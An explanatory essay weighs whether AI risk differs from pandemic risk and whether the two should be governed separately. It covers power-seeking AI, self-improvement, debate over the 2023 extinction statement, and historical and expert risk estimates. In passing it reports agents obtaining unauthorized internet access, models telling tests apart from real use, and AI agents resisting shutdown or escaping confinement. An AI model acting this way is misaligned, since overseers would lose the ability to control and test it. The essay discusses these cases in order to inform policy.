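# Whether AI risk differs fundamentally from pandemic risk and should be governed separately

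## What is being compared, and what governing the two risks separately would mean

Pandemic risk is the risk of a disease spreading worldwide, whether it comes from nature, a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. AI risk is the risk of large-scale harm from artificial intelligence through misuse by people, loss of control or disruption of society. Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. People who study catastrophes often discuss the two risks together. A 2023 public statement listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics, and the AI company Anthropic named its safety levels after laboratory biosafety levels. Critics say such comparisons fail because AI systems can pursue goals, may speed up their own development and resemble nothing in nature. Whether the critics are right depends on which kinds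 of pandemic and AI harm are being compared, and on what governing them separately would mean.

### Sources of pandemic risk and routes of AI risk

Public health planners sort pandemics by where the pathogen comes from. The U.S. government's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022) describes natural, accidental and deliberate threats. About 75 percent of new or emerging infectious threats to human health come from animals. Travel, urban growth and habitat loss help these threats spread. Even the best-equipped laboratories can release a pathogen through human error or mechanical failure. Several states have run secret biological weapons programmes, and terrorist groups have tried to obtain such weapons.

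The strategy nevertheless covers all these threats in a single plan, to make the most efficient use of the country's staff and equipment. The source of a pandemic matters a great deal for prevention but much less once people fall ill, because hospitals then need much the same tests, beds and vaccines however the outbreak began. *Contingency planning for a deliberate release of smallpox in Great Britain*, for example, models the use of ordinary methods, isolating patients and tracing their contacts, to respond to an attack.

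AI risks can be grouped by how the technology leads to harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, distinguishes malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions include loss of control and everyday unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, though unreliability matters less in a comparison with pandemics. Systemic risks follow from wide adoption and include lost jobs and weakened human judgement.

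*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) instead sorts AI risks by cause: malicious use, competition between developers, accidents in organizations and "rogue" AI systems. Sorting by cause makes it easier to see where the two fields differ. Both have attackers and accidents, but natural outbreaks have no equivalent in AI, and pandemics don't involve anything like a system that causes harm because of its own objectives.

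### Three claimed differences

Critics of the comparison probably put the most emphasis on agency, the capacity to pursue a goal by choosing among actions and changing course when one is blocked. Agency in this sense does not imply consciousness. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that a sufficiently capable AI agent with the wrong objectives would have reason to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any objective. It would therefore work against people who tried to stop it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not act to prevent the cleanup. Carlsmith considers pathogens a closer analogy because they replicate, but still finds that they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics through variation and selection, without predicting what a doctor will prescribe next. If this is right,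 public health tools are suited to hazards that do not plan around them, whereas a capable AI agent would.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The idea goes back to a 1965 essay by I. J. Good, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) takes as its starting point. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months or less, too fast for normal policymaking to keep up. An epidemic can also spread faster than a government can respond, but the virus usually changes only modestly, so what doctors learn about it in the first month still helps them in the sixth. Safety tests on an AI model could lose their value much sooner if its successor arrives within weeks and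 can do things that nobody tested for.

The remaining claim is that AI has no natural analogue, meaning a naturally occurring event of the same kind whose history can be used to estimate frequency and severity. Epidemiologists can study centuries of plague and influenza, but there is no comparable record of AI systems escaping human control because AI did not exist in past centuries. *Extinction of the human species*, a review, finds fairly robust data for natural threats and far greater uncertainty for those that people create. In its strongest form, the claim is that pandemic planners disagree about how to interpret a historical record, while AI planners have no such record and must rely on theory and on experiments with systems that will soon be out of date.

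The claims about agency and self-improvement are partly forecasts. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, although those capabilities were improving. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, say that productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion, though they are likely approaching it. It would be a mistake to treat either difference as an established property of today's AI, or to wait for certainty before asking what it would imply.

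### Why the answer depends on the pair

The critics' case is strongest when a natural influenza outbreak is compared with an AI agent that pursues a goal its operators never intended. Unlike influenza, the agent can plan and might contribute to a more capable successor. It also has no long history like influenza's from which to estimate the odds.

An engineered pathogen and a misused AI model are much more alike, because both involve a human adversary. An attacker who finds one laboratory well guarded can look for another with weaker security. A user whose request a model refuses can rephrase it or break it into smaller steps, which still sometimes works, according to Bengio and colleagues. Past outbreaks are also a less useful guide to engineered pathogens than to influenza, because people could design pathogens to be more lethal or more transmissible than natural ones, as Hendrycks and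 colleagues warn. *Extinction of the human species* lists pandemics among the human-made threats, together with nuclear war. The difference in available data is therefore partly between natural and human-made hazards, and only partly between disease and AI.

The two risks overlap when someone misuses an AI model to help make a pathogen and then deliberately starts a pandemic with it. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

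Social disruption from AI, by contrast, has no close counterpart in pandemics. An AI system that replaces a clerk by doing the clerk's job well has not malfunctioned, and no attacker is involved. Epidemics also disrupt economies, but they do so by making people ill or keeping them apart, and authorities can aim to end the outbreak. It is much less clear what the equivalent aim would be for a technology that people and firms have chosen to adopt.

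Carlsmith says that power-seeking AI differs from other AI problems, as well as from other technologies, because it would be an adversary rather than a source of passive damage. Someone who accepts his argument in full therefore has a reason to treat loss of control differently from pandemics, but not yet a reason to treat all AI risk differently.

### What "separately" can mean

Proposals to govern the two risks separately can refer to at least three things, which do not have to go together.

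- Different rules: AI developers and, say, virology laboratories have to meet different requirements.
- Different institutions: one body writes and enforces the requirements for AI, and another does so for pandemics.
- Different risk assessments and budgets: governments estimate each danger on its own and fund the work against it from its own pot.

Biodefense shows that risks can call for different rules without calling for different institutions or plans. Laboratory safety practices address accidents, controls on access to dangerous pathogens address attackers, and attention to animal health addresses natural outbreaks, so a farmer and a laboratory director have quite different duties. The U.S. government still coordinates all of this through a single strategy, and few people would conclude from these different duties that natural outbreaks and bioterrorism need unconnected plans.

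Separate agencies could also apply similar rules. For example, a health agency and an AI regulator could share no staff but both require organizations to report serious accidents within a fixed time, in nearly identical wording. This may make sense because few people can interpret both a report about a virus and one about a language model.

Assessing risks together does not commit anyone to shared rules either. *No Place to Hide?* examines which places are most resilient to pandemics, nuclear war, large volcanic eruptions, large-scale cyberattacks and several other hazards. It finds that some strengths, such as self-sufficiency in food and good governance, help against many of these hazards, but that no place is resilient to all of them. A government could use these findings to decide how much grain to store without adopting the same rules for every hazard. AI could be included in such an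 assessment without being governed by the same rules as the other hazards.

One could favour assessing the two risks together but funding them separately. A joint assessment lets a government compare whether its next million would do more good in vaccine research or in testing AI models. A shared fund, however, might let panic over one risk cause neglect of the other. The U.S. strategy describes a "cycle of panic and neglect" in the financing of work against infectious disease.

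### A test for borrowed tools

The three claimed differences are too general to settle whether any particular policy can move from one field to the other. A more useful test is whether the condition the policy relies on holds in the new field. That determines whether the policy carries over, however similar or different the two hazards are in other ways.

Quarantine, for example, separates people who may have caught a disease but have no symptoms yet, whereas isolation separates people who are ill. Health workers need to know how the disease passes from one person to another to tell who was exposed. They also need to know the upper limit of the incubation period, the time between infection and first symptoms, to decide when to release people. Under the British smallpox plan, traced contacts without symptoms remain under observation until they fall ill or pass that limit.

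How well isolation and quarantine work also depends on when people become infectious. *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19* recounts how Fraser and colleagues, after the SARS epidemic of 2002–3, identified three quantities that determine whether such measures can contain an outbreak. The first is the basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. The second is the generation time, the average interval between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. The third is the share of transmission that happens before symptoms or without any, here written θ.

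A simplified calculation shows why θ matters so much. If health workers isolated every patient perfectly at the first symptom, each case would still infect R₀ × θ others, and the outbreak would shrink only if this product were below 1. Suppose R₀ is 3. If a tenth of transmission occurs before symptoms, each case infects 0.3 others and the outbreak dies out. If half occurs before symptoms, each case infects 1.5 others and the outbreak grows despite equally strict isolation.

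Real diseases differ in this respect. According to *Asymptomatic and presymptomatic transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, a systematic review, infectiousness in SARS peaked 7 to 10 days after symptoms began, which left time to find and isolate patients. Viral load in seasonal influenza peaks about one day after symptoms begin, so contact tracing has to reach back to the days before symptoms. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* suggests that a difference of this kind may explain why SARS was far easier to control than COVID-19. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* notes that tracing and quarantine succeeded against smallpox and SARS but failed against foot-and-mouth disease in British livestock. A tool that works against one infection can thus fail against another, and people don't generally take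 this as proof that the two infections need separate governing bodies.

The test gives a mixed result for AI, because confinement carries over only in part and with less assurance. Suppose a company confines a new model to a closed computer system and watches how it behaves. Confinement relies on knowing the ways out, and engineers know many of them, such as network connections and staff accounts. But a capable agent may find one they missed. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which agents at OpenAI obtained internet access that nobody had authorized.

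Waiting carries over to AI much less well. A smallpox contact who is still healthy after the longest incubation period can safely be released, but no known period of good behaviour shows that a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, so a month without problems under observation may say little about the month after release. For a model whose main danger is misuse, waiting serves no purpose, because the harm depends on who later gets access to it.

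### Lasting and temporary differences

When a condition doesn't hold for AI, the reason matters. Some differences come from the hazard itself. A pathogen needs living hosts and takes time to pass between them, whereas a model is a set of files that anyone who holds them can copy exactly. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, nobody can recall it. No law will change that, so a policy that depends on recall will keep failing for such models.

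Other differences reflect how recently governments turned to AI. Pandemic planners can build on the International Health Regulations, whose present form dates from 2005, and on national strategies that have been revised for years. In 2025, 12 AI companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, but most such measures remain voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to write them into law. These gaps count less against borrowing from pandemic governance than the lasting differences do, though comparisons of the two fields often list both as if they counted equally. The lack of an established body to receive AI accident reports, for example, is no evidence that such reporting cannot work, and it may be a good reason to copy the arrangement from a field that has one.

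Some differences are hard to classify as lasting or temporary. Agency looks lasting, but the number of AI agents in the world depends partly on what companies decide to build, because, as Carlsmith points out, many useful tasks, such as translation, do not seem to require systems that plan. Researchers also still understand little of how models work internally, and it is unclear whether more research will change that or new models will keep outpacing the research.

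A missing law is a temporary difference, but if AI research accelerates as Chan and colleagues think possible, the law could pass too late to be useful. They therefore urge governments to prepare in advance, starting with standard reports from companies on how far they have automated their own research.

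## The 2023 extinction statement and the dispute over comparing AI with pandemics

The best-known comparison of AI with pandemics is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco. The *Statement* reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." In a short preamble, the Center explained that people could find it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and that it wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern.

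Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed the statement. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors at Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology among the signatories.

### What the signatories claimed

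The statement gives priority to the risk of extinction from AI by listing it with pandemics and nuclear war, which governments already take very seriously. Readers could reasonably understand this as a claim that the three deserve roughly equal priority, although the signatories did not rank them. The signatories also did not claim that AI resembles a disease or that the same measures would work against both. Such a claim would be odd given the list, because pandemics and nuclear war have so little in common and call for different measures, such as vaccines and arms treaties. Someone could therefore sign the statement and still want governments to handle AI entirely separately from pandemics.

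The press release went a little further, with a headline that put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said nuclear weapons showed that countries could cooperate to reduce a risk, and he asked for the same effort on AI. He also said the public had paid little attention to pandemics before COVID-19, so it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. The advice to set up institutions early could be sound even if AI behaves nothing like a virus. It is also incomplete, since the International Health Regulations were about fifteen years old when COVID-19 arrived and did not prevent the pandemic.

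### Objections in 2023

Most critics disputed whether AI extinction risk should be a global priority and said little about the comparison with pandemics. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They considered pandemics and nuclear war urgent because COVID-19 was still circulating and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They argued that if the signatories believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories believed the danger was further off, which the three critics thought more likely, then harms that AI was already causing should come first.

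This overlooks that a danger several years away can be urgent now if preparing for it also takes years, which is roughly what Hendrycks meant by his remark about COVID-19. The critics' expectation that runaway AI would need a major scientific advance also looks less certain than it did in 2023, because Chan and colleagues now think automated AI research is probably approaching the level that could set off an intelligence explosion.

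Another of their arguments has held up better. Lazar and colleagues expected that a "rogue human" with AI's help could cause whatever harm people feared from a rogue AI, and could do so much sooner. In 2025, developers added safeguards against people of this kind, specifically novices trying to make biological weapons. The three also distrusted industry leaders who called for regulation, because they thought the proposed rules would cement those leaders' power.

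Others raised similar suspicions. The Los Angeles Times, in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, both of Mila, the Montreal institute where Bengio also works, objected to the focus on a rogue superintelligence. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) still argued for dealing with more urgent AI harms first, partly because researchers have limited resources. These criticisms concern how to rank AI's harms against each other, and they would largely apply even if the signatories had never mentioned pandemics.

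Lazar and colleagues wrote that the future of AI is within collective human control, perhaps more so than the future of pandemics. An AI model exists only because somebody built it, whereas nobody decides whether a virus will pass from a bat to a farmer. This difference in kind makes AI look easier to govern, while agency and self-improvement make it look harder. However, each developer controls only its own models, so one company that stops cannot make its rivals stop. The contrast also applies only to natural outbreaks, since people choose to make engineered pathogens too.

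### Earlier claims that AI is different in kind

Some writers had treated AI as different from other risks long before the statement. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), called AI the hardest of the global risks to discuss. Analysts can use past asteroid strikes to estimate a small annual probability of another, and physicists can use a well-confirmed theory to rule out some imagined disasters, but neither method works for AI. Yudkowsky also thought that AI did not belong on the same graph as progress in medicine or energy, because intelligence produces such progress and an AI, unlike other technologies, could begin to do its own engineering. For the same reason, he thought AI might solve other existential risks, a potential benefit that pandemics do not offer.

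He concluded that the lack of statistics and precise models made AI catastrophes "more worrisome, not less". That does not necessarily follow. In a forum note, Ben Garfinkel observes that people tend to worry more about existential risks that are harder to analyse, citing the ranking in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which includes both AI and engineered pandemics. The least understood risks may really be the most dangerous, or people may worry more simply because they know less. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 10 percent probability should expect a 90 percent chance that complete knowledge would relieve their concern.

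Elsewhere in his chapter, Yudkowsky suggests that two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a person is to a petunia. If he is right, "AI" is too broad a category to compare with pathogens, and each comparison has to specify the AI system.

*Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, states most plainly that modern AI based on deep learning is a fundamentally new concept. The idea of stacking layers of artificial neurons dates from the 1950s, but in science a large enough increase in scale can produce something different. The post responds to articles that dismiss AI as just like some earlier technology. It also warns that people don't understand AI well enough to draw confident analogies. That lack of understanding is also a reason to be careful about claiming confidently that AI is unlike everything else.

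### Manheim's three comparisons

David Manheim's short forum post *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024) attacks the comparison itself most directly. It compares the two risks on attack surface, mitigation and standards, and concludes that the differences are much more compelling than the similarities. Manheim calls the interaction between the risks, such as AI helping someone make a pathogen, a critical but different topic and leaves it aside.

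An attack surface is the set of points through which something can do harm. Manheim says that the attack surface for pathogens is their hosts' bodies. Human bodies hardly change, evolution has given them defences, and medical researchers understand them better every year. AI could do harm through bodies too, but also through insecure computers, courts, political systems, infrastructure and the economy. Few of these are known to be robust, and most did not develop under attack as immune systems did.

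On mitigation, he estimates that the world spends tens of trillions of dollars a year on health, and notes that it has at times redirected much of this to fight pandemics. Decades of effort have reduced laboratory accidents, and a treaty bans biological weapons. The field of AI risk had at most a few thousand people and, on an optimistic count, a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and its methods were almost entirely theoretical.

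The figures overstate a real gap in funding, because one covers health care in general and the other covers only specialists in AI risk. A fairer comparison would use the budget for pandemic preparedness. Manheim also judges the biological weapons ban generously when he describes recent breaches as few, small and unsuccessful, given that several states have run secret programmes.

The third comparison concerns standards. Rules require people to report certain diseases to well-known bodies. Laboratories have safety standards that work when staff follow them, though Manheim admits that people often ignore the weaker requirements for work whose danger is only suspected. In AI, he wrote, it was unclear what anyone should report, no body existed to receive reports, and many researchers actively opposed safeguards. Biologists generally accept precautions because they are personally at risk. A virologist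 who makes a mistake may be the first to fall ill, while an engineer who trains a dangerous model is usually in no more danger than anyone else.

Manheim's conclusion is milder than his title. He writes that the differences are not in themselves reasons to reject similar strategies in the two fields, but should be taken as a warning against careless comparison.

### Replies about crops and immunology

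One reader objected that pathogens can also attack agriculture and ecosystems. Manheim answered that other hosts, like humans, change little, have adapted to disease and are increasingly well understood. He is right that a pathogen still has to infect something alive, but his answer is weaker on how well those hosts can resist. Farmers often breed crops for yield and plant them in uniform fields, where one disease can spread through the whole crop.

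Another reader doubted that immunology is well understood, saying that an immunologist asked whether a new vaccine will cause an autoimmune reaction would answer that laboratory tests and then trials are needed. Manheim agreed that immunology has no exact model like those in physics, but replied that it has trusted, if expensive, methods for finding the answer. He said that developers cannot verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it, and that they learn little about later misuse even then.

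This reply changes the argument, probably for the better, by making the important difference whether a reliable test exists. For regulation, that matters more than whether scientists can explain the result. Drug regulators approve medicines on trial evidence even when nobody fully understands how the medicines work. They can do so partly because a vaccine behaves the same in a trial as in ordinary use, whereas AI models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use.

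### When an analogy is legitimate

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to weighing similarities against differences at all. As an example, he asked whether he and Manheim are more alike than different. They are nearly identical in a conversation about animal anatomy, but probably quite different in one about films. Byrnes argued that the question has no answer unless it is asked for some purpose. A particular difference between AI and biology may invalidate a particular point someone is making, but it cannot count against the analogy in general.

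*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* sets out the logic behind this. Let B be the familiar case, A the new one and C the conclusion:

B ⇒ C
A ~ B
∴ A ⇒ C

The symbol ~ means "sufficiently similar in the relevant ways", and which ways are relevant depends on C. Manheim accepts one comparison with COVID-19: AI progress is exponential, and the pandemic showed that people need to intervene early against exponential growth. Here C is early action, and the relevant similarity is the pattern of growth. But he rejects the claim that AI needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are. In that case C stands for dozens of rules that rely on different facts about pathogens, so no single similarity could support them all.

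Matthijs Maas (2023), in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, takes a position close to Byrnes's, that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a given purpose. He catalogues 55 analogies for AI, including a nuclear weapon, a living organism and a toxin that pollutes society, but not pandemics or pathogens. Maas does not claim the catalogue is complete, so the omission proves little, but it may mean that biology has influenced AI policy more through borrowed tools than as a description of AI.

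Manheim replied to Byrnes that ideal reasoners could separate the similarities from the differences, but that people in practice were not doing so. A 2011 study described by Maas gives his worry some support. Participants read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus" and then recommended policies. Those who read about a virus put more emphasis on public-health-style measures, although a majority in both groups still preferred law and order. The study was about crime, but a person who hears AI described as a pathogen might likewise lean towards quarantine and containment before asking whether they would work.

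People can't realistically avoid analogies altogether. One commenter pointed out that even a sentence beginning "AI is a system that…" makes listeners think of other systems they know. Technical terms do this too. Maas notes that "frontier" in "frontier model" can suggest a wild space with little oversight. An explicit comparison with pandemics at least lets readers check where it fails.

By the end of the exchange, Manheim and Byrnes were close to agreement. Manheim suggested his title could have been "Biorisk is Often an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk", and Byrnes agreed this would be an improvement. They still disagreed about the original title, because Manheim was worried about careless readers and Byrnes about what the title meant.

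### Which of Manheim's differences will last

The comparison of standards is now the most outdated. California and the European Union now require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to a public body, so AI no longer lacks reporting rules or anyone to receive reports. Opposition among researchers was also never universal, since many of the most prominent had signed the extinction statement a year before Manheim wrote.

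Most of his points about mitigation also hold only for now. Governments and companies can choose to hire more people and spend more money at any time. States could in principle agree to ban dangerous AI as they banned biological weapons, but they may find it harder to define what the ban covers, because the same model can help attackers find software flaws and help defenders repair them. Researchers don't yet know whether AI will ever have a test as trustworthy as a clinical trial.

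The difference in personal danger looks lasting, because a faulty model cannot infect the engineer who trained it and regulation cannot change that. Lawmakers can partly make up for this with fines or liability, which would give AI developers a personal reason for caution, as virologists already have. This is an argument for enforcing rules more strictly in AI than in laboratory biology, even where the rules are similar.

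The attack-surface argument also still holds, though "near unlimited" is too strong for any particular system. A chatbot without internet access can do harm only through the people who read its answers. An agent with a company's passwords and permission to make payments can do harm in many more ways, and each new permission adds to them. AI's broad attack surface is therefore a lasting difference from pandemics, though its size at any given time depends partly on what firms connect their systems to. Firms do not always control those connections, as when the OpenAI agents obtained unauthorized internet access.

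Pandemics also disrupt schools and trade, but stopping transmission largely ends that harm. No single step would do the same for AI. A government that secured every computer network would still have to worry about a model that persuades voters or helps someone make a weapon.

Manheim's point that bodies are static targets does not clearly favour pandemic defence. Doctors can build on decades of knowledge because the human body stays much the same, but they cannot redesign it. Constant changes to software create new flaws, but engineers can sometimes fix one within days. Maas notes that publishing software flaws has traditionally helped defenders, but that this may not hold for AI, because the social vulnerabilities it exploits can be very costly or impossible to patch. For example, a bank can fix its login page much faster than its customers can learn to distrust a familiar voice on the telephone.

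A wide attack surface is a reason to control AI models at the developer, where one safeguard can block many routes to harm. This does not work once a model's weights are published, because users can remove the safeguards. The remaining defence is to protect each target separately, and much of that work would fall to bank supervisors, electricity regulators and election officials rather than to a specialized AI agency. Where the target is the human body, that work would fall to the health agencies that already prepare for pandemics.

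## Estimating the odds with and without a historical record

A government deciding how much to spend against a disaster usually wants to know how likely it is. For pandemics, analysts can start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a given period. Critics who say that AI has no natural analogue mean that nobody can do this for AI. A base rate is useful only if people have recorded enough events, or enough years without one, and if whatever caused the events still works in much the same way.

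### Four centuries of epidemics

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues used records going back to 1600 to estimate the yearly chance of an extreme epidemic. They measured each epidemic's intensity as its deaths divided by the world population when it began and by its length in years. The 1918–20 influenza, which killed about 32 million people by the estimate they used, had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people per year. In a population of eight billion, that would mean about 46 million deaths a year.

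The team studied 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 to find out how severe epidemics tend to be. They left out later ones because vaccines and effective treatments had changed how epidemics end. Exact death tolls existed for only 182 of the 395, and most of the rest were probably small. A single curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, fitted the intensities of very different diseases. At the severe end, the share of epidemics above a given intensity i falls roughly in proportion to i^−0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare.

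Because one curve fitted the whole period, the team assumed that the odds of an epidemic being severe had stayed the same since 1600. The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold, so they let it change over time. Let H be the chance that any one epidemic reaches the intensity of 1918, and n the number of epidemics in a year. The chance that at least one of them reaches it is

1 − (1 − H)^n

The fitted curve gives an H of about 0.35 percent. A year with 12 epidemics, the most in the data, would therefore have about a 4 percent chance, and a year with none would have zero chance. The team averaged these yearly chances over 20-year periods.

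By this method, the yearly probability of an epidemic at least as intense as the one in 1918 has ranged from 0.11 to 0.89 percent since 1600. It was about 0.55 percent around 1918. It is about 0.11 percent, or once in 877 years, at the rate of new epidemics in 2000–2019.

These are corrected figures. Marani and colleagues originally published a range of 0.27 to 1.9 percent and a present rate of once in 400 years. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) cut the present estimate by more than half. The corrected article still opens with a 38 percent chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in one's lifetime, although its revised calculation gives 17 percent.

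Other estimates are higher. *Pandemic risk*, an article on expected losses from pandemics, cites a model built for the insurance industry in which the annual probability of an influenza outbreak on the scale of 1918 is 0.5 to 1.0 percent. That is roughly four to nine times the corrected figure, even though it covers only influenza.

Small yearly chances add up over a lifetime. If the probability of such a pandemic is 0.5 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one is 0.995 for a single year and 0.995^75, or about 0.69, for 75 years. That leaves a 31 percent chance of at least one in 75 years. A yearly probability of 0.11 percent gives about 8 percent.

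Estimates based on a long historical record still differ by up to about a factor of ten, but a health ministry could reasonably decide to store vaccines at either end of that range. The estimates also assume that the causes of epidemics stay the same, which is only roughly true. Marani and colleagues calculate that if environmental change tripled the rate at which new diseases emerge, an epidemic like that of 1918 would occur about once in 292 years.

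### Learning from years in which nothing happened

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe on this scale, so there are no events to count. Analysts can still learn something from quiet years. If a catastrophe has the same probability p every year, the chance of n years in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a long quiet period very unlikely. The usual convention is to reject any p that would have given the observed quiet period less than a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound:

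p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Years without an event | 95 percent upper bound on the yearly probability |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 100 | 3 percent |
| 200,000 | 0.0015 percent (about 1 in 67,000) |

Four years without an AI catastrophe, roughly the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, cannot rule out a yearly risk as high as 53 percent. That figure is an upper bound, not an estimate of the risk, and it is too high to be very informative. If the yearly risk were 30 percent, there would still be a 24 percent chance of four years in a row without a catastrophe. On this evidence alone, it would take about 2,600 years without an AI catastrophe to bring the bound down to the 0.11 percent that Marani and colleagues give for a repeat of the 1918 pandemic.

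Counting from the 1950s, when AI research began, would give seventy years without a catastrophe of this kind and a bound of about 4 percent. That bound would not apply to systems that might cause one, because the computers of 1960 could not have. The same problem will recur as models improve. Ten years without a catastrophe from today's models would be weak evidence about the models of 2036, so waiting for a longer record will not help much while the technology keeps changing.

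### 200,000 years of survival

Modern humans have existed for roughly 200,000 years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to put an upper bound on the risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including causes nobody has thought of yet. The paper assumes a constant extinction rate μ, so the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and examines which rates would make such a long survival implausible.

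Their results depend on how implausible a rate has to be before they reject it. If they reject rates that give humanity less than a 1 in 10 chance of lasting this long, the yearly risk is below 1 in 87,000. If they reject only rates that give it less than a one in a million chance, the risk is below 1 in 14,000. The table's figure of 1 in 67,000 lies between these because it uses a cutoff of 1 in 20. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the 1 in 87,000 bound to 1 in 870,000.

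One objection is that a long history of survival might reflect luck rather than low risk, because if humans had died out 50,000 years ago, no one would be here to count the years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this form of survivorship bias by assuming that after humans come into existence, they must pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before they can study their own past.

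If that step can happen by chance at any time, the bias is small. Even when the step would take billions of years on average, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two. Under a high extinction rate, the few lineages that developed science would have done so unusually quickly, before they could go extinct, so they would have a shorter past than humans do.

The bias becomes severe only if the step takes a nearly fixed time, say 200,000 years, with almost no chance of happening sooner. Every observer would then see a past at least that long, whatever the true risk, and could learn nothing about the risk from its length. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed time implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing of human development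 seems to have varied a great deal. The bounds are also consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals, which have little to do with whether humans are around to study them.

The more important limit is that the bounds apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge, citing earlier work by Manheim, that a natural disease that would once have wiped out a single region could now spread much further through modern travel. The bounds still imply that modern conditions would have to have raised the risk at least 14-fold, and perhaps 870-fold, for natural disease to carry more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year. No comparable calculation exists for AI, because there is no earlier level of risk to multiply.

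### Asking people for their estimates

Without a historical record, analysts mostly ask informed people what they think. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the odds of an existential catastrophe within the next century, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He put them at roughly 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. He presents these as personal judgements that could easily be three times too high or too low.

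The long record gives some support to Ord's figure for natural pandemics. A yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 from all natural causes together is about 1 in 8,700 per century, which is close to his figure. No similar record constrains his other two figures.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Specialists in each risk and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting shorter-term events, gave probabilities and spent months trying to persuade one another. The median specialist gave about a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38 percent. For engineered pathogens, the figures were about 1 percent and 0.01 percent.

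The two groups' estimates thus differed by a factor of about eight for AI and about a hundred for engineered pathogens. The gap over AI was larger in percentage points, and ratios between very small numbers can exaggerate a disagreement. Still, the results do not suggest that AI is uniquely hard to judge. Months of argument did little to bring the groups together on either risk, perhaps because no record exists to show who is right. The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to current opinion.

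A newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), looks at a shorter period. The researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. The study, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can revise their own. TechTarget reports that this method is also used in nuclear safety and pandemic forecasting.

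The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before. For 18 of the 24 risks, the average estimate was at least 10 percent. It was highest for dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5 percent, followed by AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, at 21 percent. If governments and companies instead took practical and cost-effective precautions, the experts expected both to fall to about 12 percent, but they put no risk below 5 percent.

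Comparing these numbers directly with the 0.11 percent yearly chance of another 1918-scale pandemic would exaggerate the relative danger of AI, because Saeri and colleagues count an outcome as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would qualify. A 1918-scale pandemic today would kill tens of millions of people, and even a mild pandemic could probably exceed the financial threshold.

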